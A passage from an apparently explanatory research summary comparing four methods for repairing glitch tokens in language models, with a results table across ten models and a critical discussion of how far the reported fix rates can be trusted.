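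Choosing a spelling for each glitch token works much better than applying one rule to all of them. Splitting every glitch token back into the two pieces it was merged from did not damage normal tokens, but it repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. Ordinary models are trained on little text in that form, so this result is weak evidence about models trained on bytes from the start.

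### Results on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on ten models, using GlitchQuiz to decide whether a token was fixed. They also tested each repair on five of the models using their realistic tasks (questions about names, copying and code completion).

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all ten models | Accuracy on realistic tasks | Added response time |
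|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | – | – | 45.2% | – |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 46.8% | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 51.9% | 0% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds an adapter | 70.73% | 713 | 57.9% | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 67.8% | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.5% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. It broke no normal tokens because its table never replaces them. This advantage is smaller than it looks, since even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of the nearly 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies.

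To check whether the replacements disturbed the words around them, Tang and colleagues repeated their questions about neighbouring words with the replacements in place. Of 1,500 answers, six changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

The repair also lowered the model's average loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token by 3.8%. This is useful evidence because those 32 tokens are the same before and after the repair, and the measurement doesn't depend on the model's ability to spell or count.

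### How far to trust the fix rates

The comparison comes from the GlitchPatch team, most of whom also worked on GlitchEdit. The two rival methods did much worse in it than in their own studies, with GlitchProber fixing 25% of glitch tokens instead of 50% and GlitchCleaner fixing 71% instead of 87%.

The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain this. When Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens a model couldn't repeat, the rates were 22.9% for GlitchProber, 56.1% for GlitchEdit, 68.3% for GlitchCleaner and 82.2% for GlitchPatch. They used mostly newer models, different prompts and their own settings for each method, any of which could matter. One would expect a lower rate for GlitchCleaner on prompts that differ from its training exercises. An independent comparison would settle how large GlitchPatch's lead is.

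The method cannot repair 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B because they have no usable alternative spelling. Most of these are single bytes or other short units. The fix rate was higher for tokens with more alternatives, rising from 85% for those with one to three spellings to 99% for those with more than 50.

The table is also specific to one version of one model, so the developer has to rebuild it after fine-tuning or any other change to the weights. Building it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which is less time than preparing any of the other three repairs. But only whoever runs the model can install the table, because a customer who sends text to a company's service can't choose the tokens.

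The most important limitation is that a "fixed" token has only passed three short tests. GlitchPatch chose its spellings using the same three kinds of prompts as the tests, worded differently, so its fix rate should be higher than its success rate on other tasks.

Results on the realistic tasks confirm this. Mean accuracy with GlitchPatch was only 67.8%, and the tokens it could not fix account for only part of the failures. GlitchPatch fixed about 85% of glitch tokens on average across the five models tested. Even if the other 15% had failed every task, accuracy on the fixed tokens would have been only about 80%. If the unfixed tokens had done as well as glitch tokens did before the repair, accuracy on the fixed tokens would have been about 72%.

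Between a fifth and just over a quarter of the tasks therefore probably failed even with tokens that had passed all three tests. Some of these failures must have happened because the tasks were difficult, but we can't tell how many without results for normal tokens.
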